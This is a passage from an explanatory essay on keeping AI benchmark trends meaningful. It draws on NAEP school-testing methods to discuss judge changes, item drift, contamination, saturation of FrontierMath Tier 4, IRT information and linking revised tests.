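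Evaluators can measure the effect of a new judge if the old one is still available. In a small bridge study, they give both judges the same stored answers, so they don't need to run the tested models again. If the old judge passes 60 of 100 answers and the new one passes 64, the change of judge raises the score on that set by four points. The difference may vary between models, so the set should include answers from weak and strong models. Evaluators can then have the new judge re-mark all the old answers, or keep the old marks and report the difference.

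Another solution is to use an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and keep. For 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, a customer service test, Artificial Analysis chose an open-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to play the customer, partly so that the same version would remain available. The firm also still marks HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Keeping an old judge makes the marking consistent, but the judge may fail to distinguish good answers from excellent ones when it marks models far more capable than itself.

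### Whether to correct a faulty item

Benchmarks contain mistakes, such as wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions and software that rejects correct work. Fixing a mistake makes the test better but also changes it. The decision to fix it should depend on whether the evaluator can apply the correction to old results too.

Suppose the key to a 100-question test has the wrong answer for five questions, so models that answer those questions correctly get no credit. An older model that knows 60% of the answers scores 57, and a newer one that knows 98% scores about 93. The measured gain is 36 points instead of 38. If the evaluator corrects the key but re-marks only the newer model, the measured gain becomes 41 points. That is 3 points too high, so correcting only one model's score has made the trend less accurate than leaving the key alone would have.

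The case for correcting the answer key grows stronger as models approach the maximum score. A model that knew every answer would score 95 on this test, and an evaluator might conclude that progress had stalled. A score much above 95 would be more worrying, because the model would most likely have memorised the key's wrong answers.

If the grading is at fault, evaluators can correct the whole trend by regrading stored answers. Artificial Analysis did this with SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The grading software had stopped programs after 60 seconds and failed some that were correct but slow, so the firm raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. In November 2026 it also regraded every model on CritPt, a physics test, after the CritPt team improved the grading.

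A fault in the question itself is harder to repair, because the older models answered the faulty version. Terminal-Bench 2.1 kept the same 89 tasks as the previous version but fixed some of their instructions and software environments. No one can tell from an old attempt what a model would have done with clearer instructions. The evaluator has to run the older models again or remove the question from every year's results, as NAEP did in 1980 with its 14 biased questions. Removing a question makes the results somewhat less precise but requires no new testing if someone kept the results for each question.

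Evaluators should also keep corrections separate from other revisions. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it corrected faulty questions, removed ones that had become too easy, dropped 600 it had published, and added new ones. The test shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000, and the firm says the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. If it had also published scores on just the unchanged questions, readers could have followed at least part of the old trend.

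### Whether a better harness counts as progress

Harnesses improve along with models. A new harness may let a model work for longer, recover from errors or summarise its earlier work when it runs out of space. If scores then rise, it is unclear whether AI has improved or the test has become easier.

NAEP faced a version of this question with calculators. A test of whether children can multiply should not allow calculators, but a test of whether they can solve everyday problems might, since people have calculators in everyday life. Similarly, a better harness is a change in the test if the trend is meant to track what AI models can do by themselves, but it is part of the progress if the trend is meant to track what people can accomplish with AI.

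An evaluator who wants to separate the two effects can test both models in both harnesses. Here are some invented results:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 50% |
| Newer model | 55% | 75% |

If the evaluator had tested each model only in the harness of its time, the score would have risen from 40% to 75%. The newer model scores 15 points higher than the older one in the old harness and 25 points higher in the new one. The new harness adds 10 points to the older model's score and 20 to the newer model's. Because the newer model makes better use of the new harness, there is no single correct way to divide the 35-point gain between model and harness. The evaluator can report the gain within each harness, which is more informative than the total.

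Keeping the old harness forever is also a problem, because its limits may start to hold back better models. For an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis allowed 100 rounds of planning and action per task. It found that this limit mostly stopped models that were stuck in a loop, and saw no consistent effect on how models performed relative to each other. It still raised the limit to 250 rounds in the next version it used and 500 steps in the one after that. A limit that only stops failures today could cut off a stronger model during a long attempt that would have succeeded, and the trend line would then flatten because of the harness.

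## How an unchanged question can come to measure something else

A question can come to measure something different even if its wording, marking and testing conditions stay the same. NAEP's science tests of 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988 all included the same question about acid rain. Students found it easier as the years went by. Kolen explains that this was presumably because acid rain was in the news, not because they had become better at science. Zwick (1992), the source of the example, concluded in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* that an item that looks the same "may nevertheless function differently as a measure of proficiency".

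Testers call this item drift. An item has drifted if test-takers of the same ability are now more or less likely to answer it correctly than before. In the IRT formula, the item's difficulty b or slope a has changed even though the wording is the same.

### How testers detect drift

A rise in correct answers to an item can come from drift or from improvement among students. To tell the two apart, analysts estimate each item's difficulty separately for each year and compare the changes across items. IRT can estimate only the difference between ability and difficulty, so they first fix one of them, for example by setting average ability to zero in both years. If students improve, every item then appears to get easier by about the same amount, and a drifting item stands out because its difficulty changes by a different amount.

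Here is an invented example with five items, all with a slope of 1:

| Item | Difficulty in year 1 | Difficulty in year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

Items A to D became 0.2 easier on average, so the students' ability probably rose by about 0.2. Item E became 0.9 easier, which is 0.7 more than that rise explains. An average student had a 27% chance of answering item E correctly in the first year. The rise in ability should have increased this to 31%, but in the second year it was 48%. An analyst who averaged all five changes would estimate the students' gain at 0.34, about 70% too high.

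Analysts also need a rule for how much movement is too much. In the robust Z method, they subtract the median change from each item's change, then divide by 0.74 times the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the changes. A few drifting items have little effect on the median or the interquartile range. In the example, the median is −0.2 and the interquartile range is 0.1, so item E gets a value of −9.5, while the other four items get values between −1.4 and 1.4.

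The National Center for Education Statistics' *Treating Items as Different Across Assessment Years* describes how NAEP's analysts also use graphs. They fit one curve to an item's results from both years, then plot the share of students at each ability level who got it right in each year. On one multiple-choice question from the fourth-grade science tests of 1996 and 2000, all the points for one year lay above the curve and all the points for the other lay below it. NAEP therefore treated the question as two separate items, one for each year. It still helped to estimate ability within each year but no longer linked the two years.

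Usually only a small share of items drifts enough to cause concern. The three reading questions that NAEP treated as new in 1994 were 1.5% of the 195 it used. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (2021) applied the robust Z method to a widely used school test and flagged 4.2% to 6.9% of items, depending on the subject. NWEA publishes the test and so has an interest in the result, but its conclusion that the scales remained stable is plausible. If drift made three of 195 items each 0.7 easier, the average would move by only 0.01.

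Deciding what to do with an item that has drifted is harder. According to Haertel, NAEP's founders wanted to measure knowledge from any source, not only school. A student who learned about acid rain from television knows more about acid rain but may not know more about electricity or cells. The acid rain question was part of a sample from all of science, and news coverage had made it a poor indicator of what students knew about the rest.

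Drift can also result from better teaching. If schools spend more time on fractions, fraction questions will become easier relative to the others, and an analyst who deletes every drifting item will delete the evidence that the extra lessons worked. In *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, Sukin (2010) explores drift as a possible sign of changes in what students have had a chance to learn. She calls the decision to keep or remove an item difficult, especially when it affects the mix of topics.

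### The end of the science trend test

By 2001, far more than one question in the science part of the LTT had problems. *Governing Board Considers Scrapping Long-Term NAEP* (Galley, 2001) reports that Gary Phillips, the acting head of NCES, told the governing board in a letter that some items were "obsolete or irrelevant in light of current scientific knowledge". The letter prompted the board's first systematic review of the trend questions. Diane Ravitch, a member of the board, said that NAEP was still asking high-school seniors the same question about computers as in 1977. She also saw that updating it would be difficult, because a reworded question would no longer be the same question.

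In May 2002 the National Assessment Governing Board decided not to report science results in 2004. Its *Long-term Trend Policy Statement* (2002) promised new science questions for later trend tests, but NAEP never brought science back to the trend test. Haertel explains that the content was seriously out of date and that no one knew how to write comparable replacements. Stedman points out that the test predated DNA testing and the Hubble Space Telescope. The science trend line ended in 1999. Over its thirty years, the average score of 17-year-olds fell from 305 to 283 and then rose to 295.

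Statistical checks would not have found all of these problems. A question can stay just as difficult for decades after scientists have lost interest in its subject. In its policy, the board therefore also requires people to review whether questions, instructions and reading passages are still current. It warns that if students become less familiar with the setting of a question, their answers may reflect something other than the intended skill.

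### Goldstein's objection

Harvey Goldstein, a British statistician, doubted that better checks could solve the problem. In 1983 he argued that testers can hardly separate changes in the questions from changes in the students, and that absolute trends in achievement may therefore be of little use. *Measuring educational standards* (Goldstein, 2004) gives the example of two researchers who used the same test to compare British reading scores from the late 1940s to the early 1960s. They thought the test had become harder because teaching and everyday language had changed so much, so they did not interpret lower scores as worse reading.

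The data cannot settle such a case. Suppose that after twenty years half the questions on a mathematics test appear 0.3 harder and the other half 0.3 easier, with average ability again set to zero in both years. If the first half is really unchanged, students have become 0.3 worse and the second half has become 0.6 easier. If the second half is unchanged, students have improved by 0.3 and the first half has become 0.6 harder. If students are just as good as before, the first half has become 0.3 harder and the second half 0.3 easier. All three explanations predict the same answers.

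In the earlier example, item E looked like the exception because the other four items agreed, but the analyst still had to assume that the majority was right. Goldstein argued that this assumption is a judgement about education, which a statistical method can use but cannot supply. He accepted the assumption for very short periods, when little else has changed. For longer periods, he preferred to study relative changes, such as whether the gap between boys and girls is growing, although he acknowledged that a switch from essays to multiple choice could alter that gap too.

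NAEP kept reporting absolute trends. At each assessment, its analysts check whether the trend questions still work as before and leave out those that are very difficult, fit the statistical model poorly, or show large changes in their estimates. Kolen thinks this helps but agrees that changes in students can be difficult to separate from changes in questions.

Goldstein is right that comparing items with one another cannot reveal a drift they all share. His objection matters more in practice when the comparison covers a longer period. Very little happened between 2022 and 2025 to change what a short reading passage demands of a 9-year-old, but a great deal did between 1971 and 2025. NAEP's regular checks could have missed a slow drift over those decades if it affected most questions.

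### How AI benchmarks drift

An AI benchmark drifts mainly because models, or the people who build them, are exposed to it. Esposito and Zhang distinguish several ways this can happen: the questions may be in a model's training data, close variants of them may be public, or developers may have tuned the model to the benchmark's format, mix of questions or scoring rule. The first is contamination in the strict sense, and they cite documented cases in GPT-4 and Llama 2, two models from 2023. Training aimed at a benchmark can raise scores even if the model was never trained on its questions.

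The closest AI counterpart of the acid-rain question is a research problem whose solution later appears in a journal. Earlier models had to work out the answer, but a model trained after publication may reproduce it from its training data. No one has leaked the benchmark, and the model has gained real knowledge, but the item no longer measures the ability to solve new problems.

NAEP's way of detecting drift often fails for AI benchmarks. It relies on the difficulty of most items staying the same, but a benchmark usually reaches the internet as a complete file, so all its items can become easier together. If all five items in the earlier example had become 0.7 easier, none would have stood out, and an analyst would have mistaken the change for a gain in ability. AI drift can also differ between models. News about acid rain reached students across the country, but one company may have trained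 on a benchmark while another removed it from its data. Goldstein's preference for relative comparisons is therefore less helpful for AI, because a ranking of two models on the same day may partly reflect which had seen more of the test.

A longer test doesn't fix this either. Esposito and Zhang write a model's benchmark score as

score = q + ξ + ε / B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ (xi) is a systematic error, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity, meaning its power to separate the best models. Adding good questions raises B and so shrinks the noise. It does nothing to ξ, which is where they put the effects of contamination and of training aimed at the test. With enough questions, an evaluator can measure an inflated score very precisely.

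Large collections of scores contain some hints of such effects but no proof. Hardy and colleagues analyzed the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the type of model or how its makers had adapted it. Some submitters may have trained their models specifically for the leaderboard. But differences between submitters also include differences in documentation and in undisclosed training methods, and the analysis did not compare old questions with new ones.

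### Comparing public questions with fresh ones

A more direct test for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind, keep them secret, and give both sets to the same models. A model that has memorised the public questions should do worse on the new ones. The new set may also happen to be harder, so the evaluator needs an older model that was trained before either set existed. Here are some invented results:

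| | Public questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Newer model | 85% | 73% | 12 points |

The older model can't have seen either set, so its gap of 2 points suggests that the fresh questions are slightly harder. About 10 points of the newer model's gap would then come from familiarity with the public set. The newer model still improved by 15 points on the fresh questions, a large gain but smaller than the 25 points on the public benchmark.

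Such comparisons require many questions. With 100 in each set, the standard error of the newer model's gap is almost 6 points, so a gap of 12 could be partly luck. With 1,000 in each set, the standard error falls to a little under 2 points.

Fresh questions reveal memorised answers, but they are less good at revealing training aimed at the format. If a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar problems, the model will do well on both the old and the fresh questions, and the gap between its scores will be small. The evaluator then needs to test the same ability in a different way that the developer had no reason to prepare for.

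Testing in American schools has allowed a comparison of this kind for years. States use their own tests to hold schools to account, which gives teachers a reason to prepare students for them, while main NAEP has much lower stakes. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year changes on the two kinds of test between 2009 and 2024, covering reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 in all 50 states and Washington, DC. Excluding periods in which a state had changed its test or its data were inadequate left 750 of a possible 1,428 state trends.

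Changes on the state tests were more positive than those on NAEP by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. This difference is small, but over ten years it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation. An earlier study of 26 states had found a difference of 0.08 between 2003 and 2005.

Teaching to the test is only one possible explanation. Schools can also affect results by choosing which students to concentrate on, or by cheating. The state tests also cover somewhat different material from NAEP, so some of the 0.05 may be real progress on skills that NAEP doesn't test. The same doubt would apply to an AI model that improved faster on a famous benchmark than on an obscure one.

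### Why NAEP has more protection

NAEP gives schools and students little reason to prepare for it. For each state, grade and subject, main NAEP typically tests about 1,750 students in around 100 schools. It reports no scores for individual students or schools, so a teacher would gain nothing by drilling a class on NAEP questions. The LTT reports only on the nation and groups within it, so states have no ranking to improve. NAEP also retires every question it publishes.

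This protection depends on policy. In 2005 the governing board considered sharing results with schools and students to persuade more twelfth-graders to take part, but rejected the idea. Kolen warned that if NAEP's results began to have serious consequences, widespread teaching to the test could threaten its trends. He thought a separate trend test might be less exposed to this pressure than the main one. Stedman calls this a catch-22, because NAEP may measure change less reliably as it becomes more relevant and better known.

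Secrecy has failed at least once. In 2001 a group in Minnesota put some of the trend test's reading questions on its website, NAEP's largest security breach up to that time. Ravitch doubted that many people would look at them, and she was probably right that the damage was limited. A 9-year-old was unlikely to find the page, and within a few years a new group of 9-year-olds would be taking the test. AI developers, by contrast, collect enormous numbers of web pages automatically, so a single posted copy of a benchmark can end up in the training data of many models and their successors.

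A famous, fixed AI benchmark lacks NAEP's other protections too. Every model answers the same questions and receives its own published score, which its developer may use in advertising. The developer can also run a public benchmark hundreds of times during training and keep the changes that raise the score. This can gradually fit the model to the benchmark even if no one intends to cheat.

### How much private questions help

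Keeping the questions private prevents models from picking them up from the web and developers from practising on them, which is why Artificial Analysis has moved most of its index to private material. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes or judging what they measure. Esposito and Zhang suggest that an evaluator can publish how it writes, reviews and scores questions, which helps others judge the benchmark, without publishing the questions, which would make the benchmark less valid.

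Most leading commercial models run on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send even private questions to the company whose model it is testing. If a company releases four models a year and the evaluator tests each one, the company's servers will receive the full set of questions four times a year. The evaluator keeps the correct answers, but the company could have experts or a stronger model work them out. The company might also contaminate a later model by accident, if it trains on stored requests without recognising the test among them.

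Agentic tasks expose more than exam questions do, because the model's requests also contain the files it opens and the results of each step. Anyone with access to those records could reconstruct much of the task.

Evaluators can reduce the risk with a contract that forbids the developer to store the questions or train on them, although they usually can't verify compliance. Open-weight models avoid the problem, since the evaluator can run them on its own computers. For other models, an evaluator could hold back part of its private set and compare results on the used and unused questions after a year or so. If a developer's newer models do much better on the used questions than on the unused ones, and its older models do not, the used questions have probably leaked. The comparison sends the held-back questions to the developer's servers, so the evaluator will need new ones for the next check.

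## How long a fixed test can measure fast-improving systems

A benchmark stops measuring the best models once they can answer nearly all of its questions, even if the questions never leaked. NAEP has had little trouble with this because average scores change slowly. Even the 21 points that 13-year-olds gained in mathematics between 1978 and 2012 are less than half the distance between two neighbouring score levels that NAEP describes. AI models can go in a year or two from failing almost every question on a benchmark to answering almost all of them correctly.

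### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics benchmarks could barely separate the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has 50 harder problems. Most of the Tier 4 writers were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who spent several weeks on a piece of research and condensed the result into a question that a computer could mark. Epoch AI once wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

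The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*), or 40 of the 41 problems then in the scored set. Astra had also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

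Between the two results, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Part of the jump from 38% to 97.6% may come from this revision. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 of the 48 problems that counted at the time. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48, and no model could get credit for them, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 29 sound problems, or 62%. But the same assumptions would raise the score at launch only from 5% to about 8%, so the revision cannot explain most of the rise since launch.

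The testing conditions changed too. Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025 because they were increasingly running into the old limit, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Leaked problems are a less likely cause of the gains, at least the earlier ones. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

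### Why a near-perfect score carries little information

IRT gives a formula for how much one answer reveals about ability. On an item with slope a, a small rise in ability changes the chance of a correct answer, P, at the rate aP(1 − P). The random variation in a single answer has variance P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives

information = a²P(1 − P)

This is largest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the result for a slope of 1.

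| Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 859 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

An item answered correctly 97% of the time gives between one-eighth and one-ninth of the information it gives at 50%. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With 100 items, the standard error is 0.2 at 50% correct and 0.59 at 97%.

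Tier 4 has only 41 scored problems, which makes the loss worse. Suppose they were all equally hard and had a slope of 1. If a model solved 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its ability would be about 1.3 units wide. If it solved 40, the interval would be about 5.5 units wide, because that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 87% to 99.9%. Two models with scores like Astra's could therefore differ greatly in ability.

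When a test saturates, models' scores also bunch together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measures how well a benchmark separates models by the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra and four other recent models on both ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC reasoning test, and Terminal-Bench Science. On ARC-AGI-1, all five scored between 97.5% and 98.5%, with a standard deviation of half a point. On Terminal-Bench Science, they scored between 21.4% and 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. A narrow spread could also mean that the models are equally good, so showing that a test has saturated requires a harder test on which the same models' scores differ.

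### Calculating a test's useful life

The IRT formula also works for whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write a model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope a now depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

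A test is most useful while the best score lies roughly between 5% and 95%. Solving the formula for C puts a score of 5% at D − 2.94/a and a score of 95% at D + 2.94/a. Models therefore have to gain about 5.9/a units of capability to cross the range. If the best models gain g units a year,

useful life in years = 5.9 / (a × g)

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The following table uses that rate and double that rate. The slopes are illustrative and scaled so that WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, has a slope of 1.

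| Slope | Useful life at 0.55 units a year | Useful life at 1.1 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 5.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 1.1 years | 6 months |

Scores on Tier 4 rose from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. Taken at face value, this means that a × g was about 5.7 a year, enough to cross the useful range in about a year. With a gain of 0.55 units, the slope would have to be about 10, but a gentler slope and faster progress in mathematics would fit the scores equally well. For 13-year-old readers, whose average has barely moved since 1971, g is close to zero, so the formula sets no practical limit on how long a fixed test can be used.

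Real benchmarks often can't use the full range of scores. If the best model already scores 30% at launch, more than a third of the benchmark's useful life is over. Ho and colleagues point out that guessing alone gives 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Faulty questions also lower the highest possible score. If all 19 faulty problems on the original Tier 4 had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been about 60%.

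### Spreading the difficulty

Including tasks of widely varying difficulty makes a test last longer, because some tasks are always near the level of the best models, but it also makes the test less precise. An item's information, summed over all levels of ability, always equals its slope a. Changing the item's difficulty therefore moves that information along the scale without adding any.

A test of 100 items, each with a slope of 2 and all equally difficult, covers about 3 units of ability. Models gaining 0.55 units a year would cross that range in a little over five years, and the standard error is 0.1 in the middle of it. If the difficulties are instead spread evenly over 10 units, the test lasts about 18 years, with a standard error of about 0.22 for most of that time. That is still as precise as the first test is when models score 5% or 95%, so the trade-off looks very good in theory.

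The hardest items are difficult to write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer experts can write harder items. The assumption is plausible, although their supporting evidence on experts' pay comes from a single company's platform. Hard problems are also difficult to check. The 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of its problems across all four tiers. Epoch AI had two AI models flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one.

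Nobody can measure how hard an item is until some models begin to solve it. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores are close to zero. Expert judgement hasn't been a reliable substitute. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest of the original FrontierMath problems to resist AI for several years. The benchmark's Tier 4 lasted just over a year, although its problems had been described as ones that might take decades.

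A test made of unsolved research problems does not need an author who knows the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, within a budget of $300. Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. An item with a 3% success rate yields as little information as one with a 97% rate, so the benchmark cannot yet measure Astra precisely. Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős result took 1.2 million lines in Lean. When comparing later models, Epoch AI plans to leave out problems whose solutions those models may have seen in training.

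### Requiring success every time

An evaluator can also make an existing test harder by requiring models to succeed on every one of several attempts at each task. If attempts are independent, requiring five successes in five attempts lowers one model's score from 97% to 86% and another's from 99% to 95%, which widens the gap between them from 2 points to 9.

Most of the benefit comes from the extra attempts, since five independent attempts provide five times as much information as one, however the evaluator scores them. The stricter rule mainly makes the difference visible, though it also extends the benchmark's useful life by a limited amount. A model reaches 95% on the stricter score when it solves about 99% of tasks on a single attempt, so the rule adds roughly 28% to the range. For a benchmark with a slope of 5 and a gain of 0.55 units a year, this adds about seven months of use.

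Attempts at the same task are usually far from independent. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The table compares OpenAI's results with the results expected if every task were equally hard and every attempt independent.

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts, if independent | Solved within four attempts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
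| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.98% | 99.2% |

Sol repeatedly fails many of the same tasks. GPT-5 did the same on FrontierMath's first three tiers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that it solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Doubling the number of runs from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 points to the share solved at least once. Repeating tasks adds very little information if a model reliably solves most of them and reliably fails the rest.

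When results vary between runs, the score depends on the scoring rule. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 solved six problems each, but only four of these were the same, so together they solved eight. The model scored 13% on either run alone, 17% if one success was enough, and 8% if both runs had to succeed. Counting any success makes a test saturate sooner, as Astra's results on SRE-Bench illustrate. Requiring success on every run delays saturation, but it changes what the test measures from what a model can do to how reliably it does it.

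### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

A score gives a model the same credit for any valid solution, whatever method it used. GPT-5.2 Pro solved two Tier 4 problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone. Both solutions were valid, but Pantone noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. When Astra solved the last remaining problem, also by Pantone, its method was close to his own, henry reports.

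In October 2026, researchers at LASR Labs and several other institutions published *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, which tests whether such differences reveal a model's ability after its scores have saturated. The paper uses transcripts, the full records of models' reasoning, messages and tool use. To recreate saturation from past results, the researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as a reference for the next. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. The researchers used the remaining, harder questions to measure the newer models' ability with IRT.

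They then tried to predict that ability using only transcripts of correct answers to the saturated questions. Every model had a perfect score on this material, so any useful information had to come from how it reached its answers. The main experiment covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 and used benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

| Method of prediction | Mean squared error |
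|---|---|
| Assume the average ability of the reference models | 1.37 |
| An AI judge scores each transcript separately | 1.01 |
| Compare numerical representations of the text | 1.01 |
| Measure simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| An AI judge compares transcripts in pairs | 0.26 |

Only the pairwise comparisons beat the first method by a statistically significant margin across the four fields together. They reduced the typical error from about 1.2 units of ability to about 0.5. They worked best in coding and cybersecurity, while the improvements in science and mathematics were not significant on their own. The judges depended heavily on the models' reasoning, and removing it made the error three to four times larger in every field except mathematics. This is a serious limitation because companies often hide the reasoning of their commercial models. But in a separate coding test with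 all reasoning hidden, the comparisons still beat the baseline for all six commercial models.

The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes that new models are no better on average than those of the previous half-year, which anyone following AI would have known was unlikely. Reading transcripts would probably have had a smaller advantage over a fairer baseline that added the usual half-year's gain.

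The method also failed in early 2025, when the tested models first included reasoning models. In mathematics, the judges underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three non-reasoning models. Removing the reasoning text only roughly halved the error. The judges had learned to estimate ability from older models, and the new ones worked differently. A trend line is most valuable when progress suddenly speeds up, which is when this method would have hidden much of the gain. The method can add evidence about models on a saturated benchmark, but it can't yet replace harder questions.

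### What a saturated test can still track

A test that no longer separates the best models can still measure how much it costs to reach a given score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined Epoch AI's benchmark results with prices Artificial Analysis had recorded since April 2024. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years.

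The rate at which prices fell varied widely. On GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the data were too sparse to establish that the price fell at all. Some of the decline reflects competition and cheaper hardware. After limiting the data to open-weight models and adjusting for hardware prices, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

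Testing the best models hasn't become cheaper, because they are larger and reason for longer. A price trend therefore has to be measured at a constant score, or it will mix falling prices with rising demands. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now charts cost, price and time per task at fixed levels of its Progress Index, so the trend depends less on a single benchmark.

The same approach can measure how far open-weight or cheaper models trail the leaders. If the best commercial model first scores 80% in January and an open-weight model does so in July, the lag is six months. On a saturating test, comparing their scores on the same day would be misleading, because the gap in scores shrinks near the maximum even if the gap in ability does not. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trail the leaders by a few months. A lag measured on one famous benchmark may understate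 the true lag if open-weight developers have trained their models for that benchmark.

Old tests can also reveal lost abilities. Epoch AI points out that if a later model fails a problem an earlier one solved, its mathematical abilities are presumably weaker. But one failure is weak evidence. In additional runs with larger budgets, Astra solved two of the Erdős problems only once in three attempts each, so a later model could easily fail them by chance. A saturated test is better for this because the earlier model solves most of its tasks nearly every time. On a test of 500 items, a fall from 97% to 93% would be almost three times its standard error.

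Evaluators need repeated attempts to tell whether a smaller fall in score is real. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 97.5%, although Fable 5.1 more than doubled Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench Science. The one-point fall could be due to chance. An evaluator could run both models ten times in the same harness on each task that only Fable 5 had solved. If Fable 5 solved one of these tasks every time and Fable 5.1 solved it only twice, Fable 5.1 would almost certainly be worse at that task.

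## Linking a revised test to the old one

A test that has aged or become too easy needs new questions. Its trend line can continue only if evaluators can work out what a score on the new version would have been on the old one. Testers use the term "linking" for any method of relating scores on two tests. Some links are so close that readers can ignore the change of test, while others give only a rough prediction of the score on the other test.

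### How closely two tests can be linked

Equating, the closest kind of link, makes a score mean the same thing whichever version of a test a student took. According to Kolen, both versions must measure the same skills in the same way, be almost equally hard, and be given under the same conditions. Question writers therefore need a specification detailed enough to produce a second version. College entrance exams such as the ACT and the SAT use different questions each time and rely on equating to correct the small differences in difficulty that remain.

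Tests that measure somewhat different abilities allow only weaker links. Kolen, following the measurement specialists Mislevy and Linn, names two, projection and statistical moderation. Projection predicts a student's score on one test from their score on the other, and requires a group of students who took both. Statistical moderation matches scores that are equally far from the average, and requires only comparable groups of students.

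Suppose test A has an average of 250 and a standard deviation of 40, test B has an average of 150 and a standard deviation of 30, and the correlation between them is 0.8. A student scores 290 on test A, one standard deviation above average. Moderation converts this to 180 on test B, also one standard deviation above average. Projection gives 174, because students who do very well on one test tend to do a little less well on the other. Projecting 174 back onto test A gives 276 instead of 290, so projection can't put the two tests on one scale.

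Moderation does convert 180 back to 290, but the result depends on which group of students is used. Students in another state might do equally well on test A but average 160 on test B, perhaps because their schools teach more of what it covers. For them, 290 on test A would convert to 190 on test B. A change in teaching can make the link inaccurate in the same way.

Weaker links can still be useful. When ACT revised its exam in 1989, it linked the new version to the old one in English, mathematics and the overall score. The link let ACT continue its trend lines and helped colleges update their cut-off scores.

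### Shared items and equivalent groups

To collect the data for a link, testers can include some of the same items in both versions or give the two versions to equivalent groups of students.

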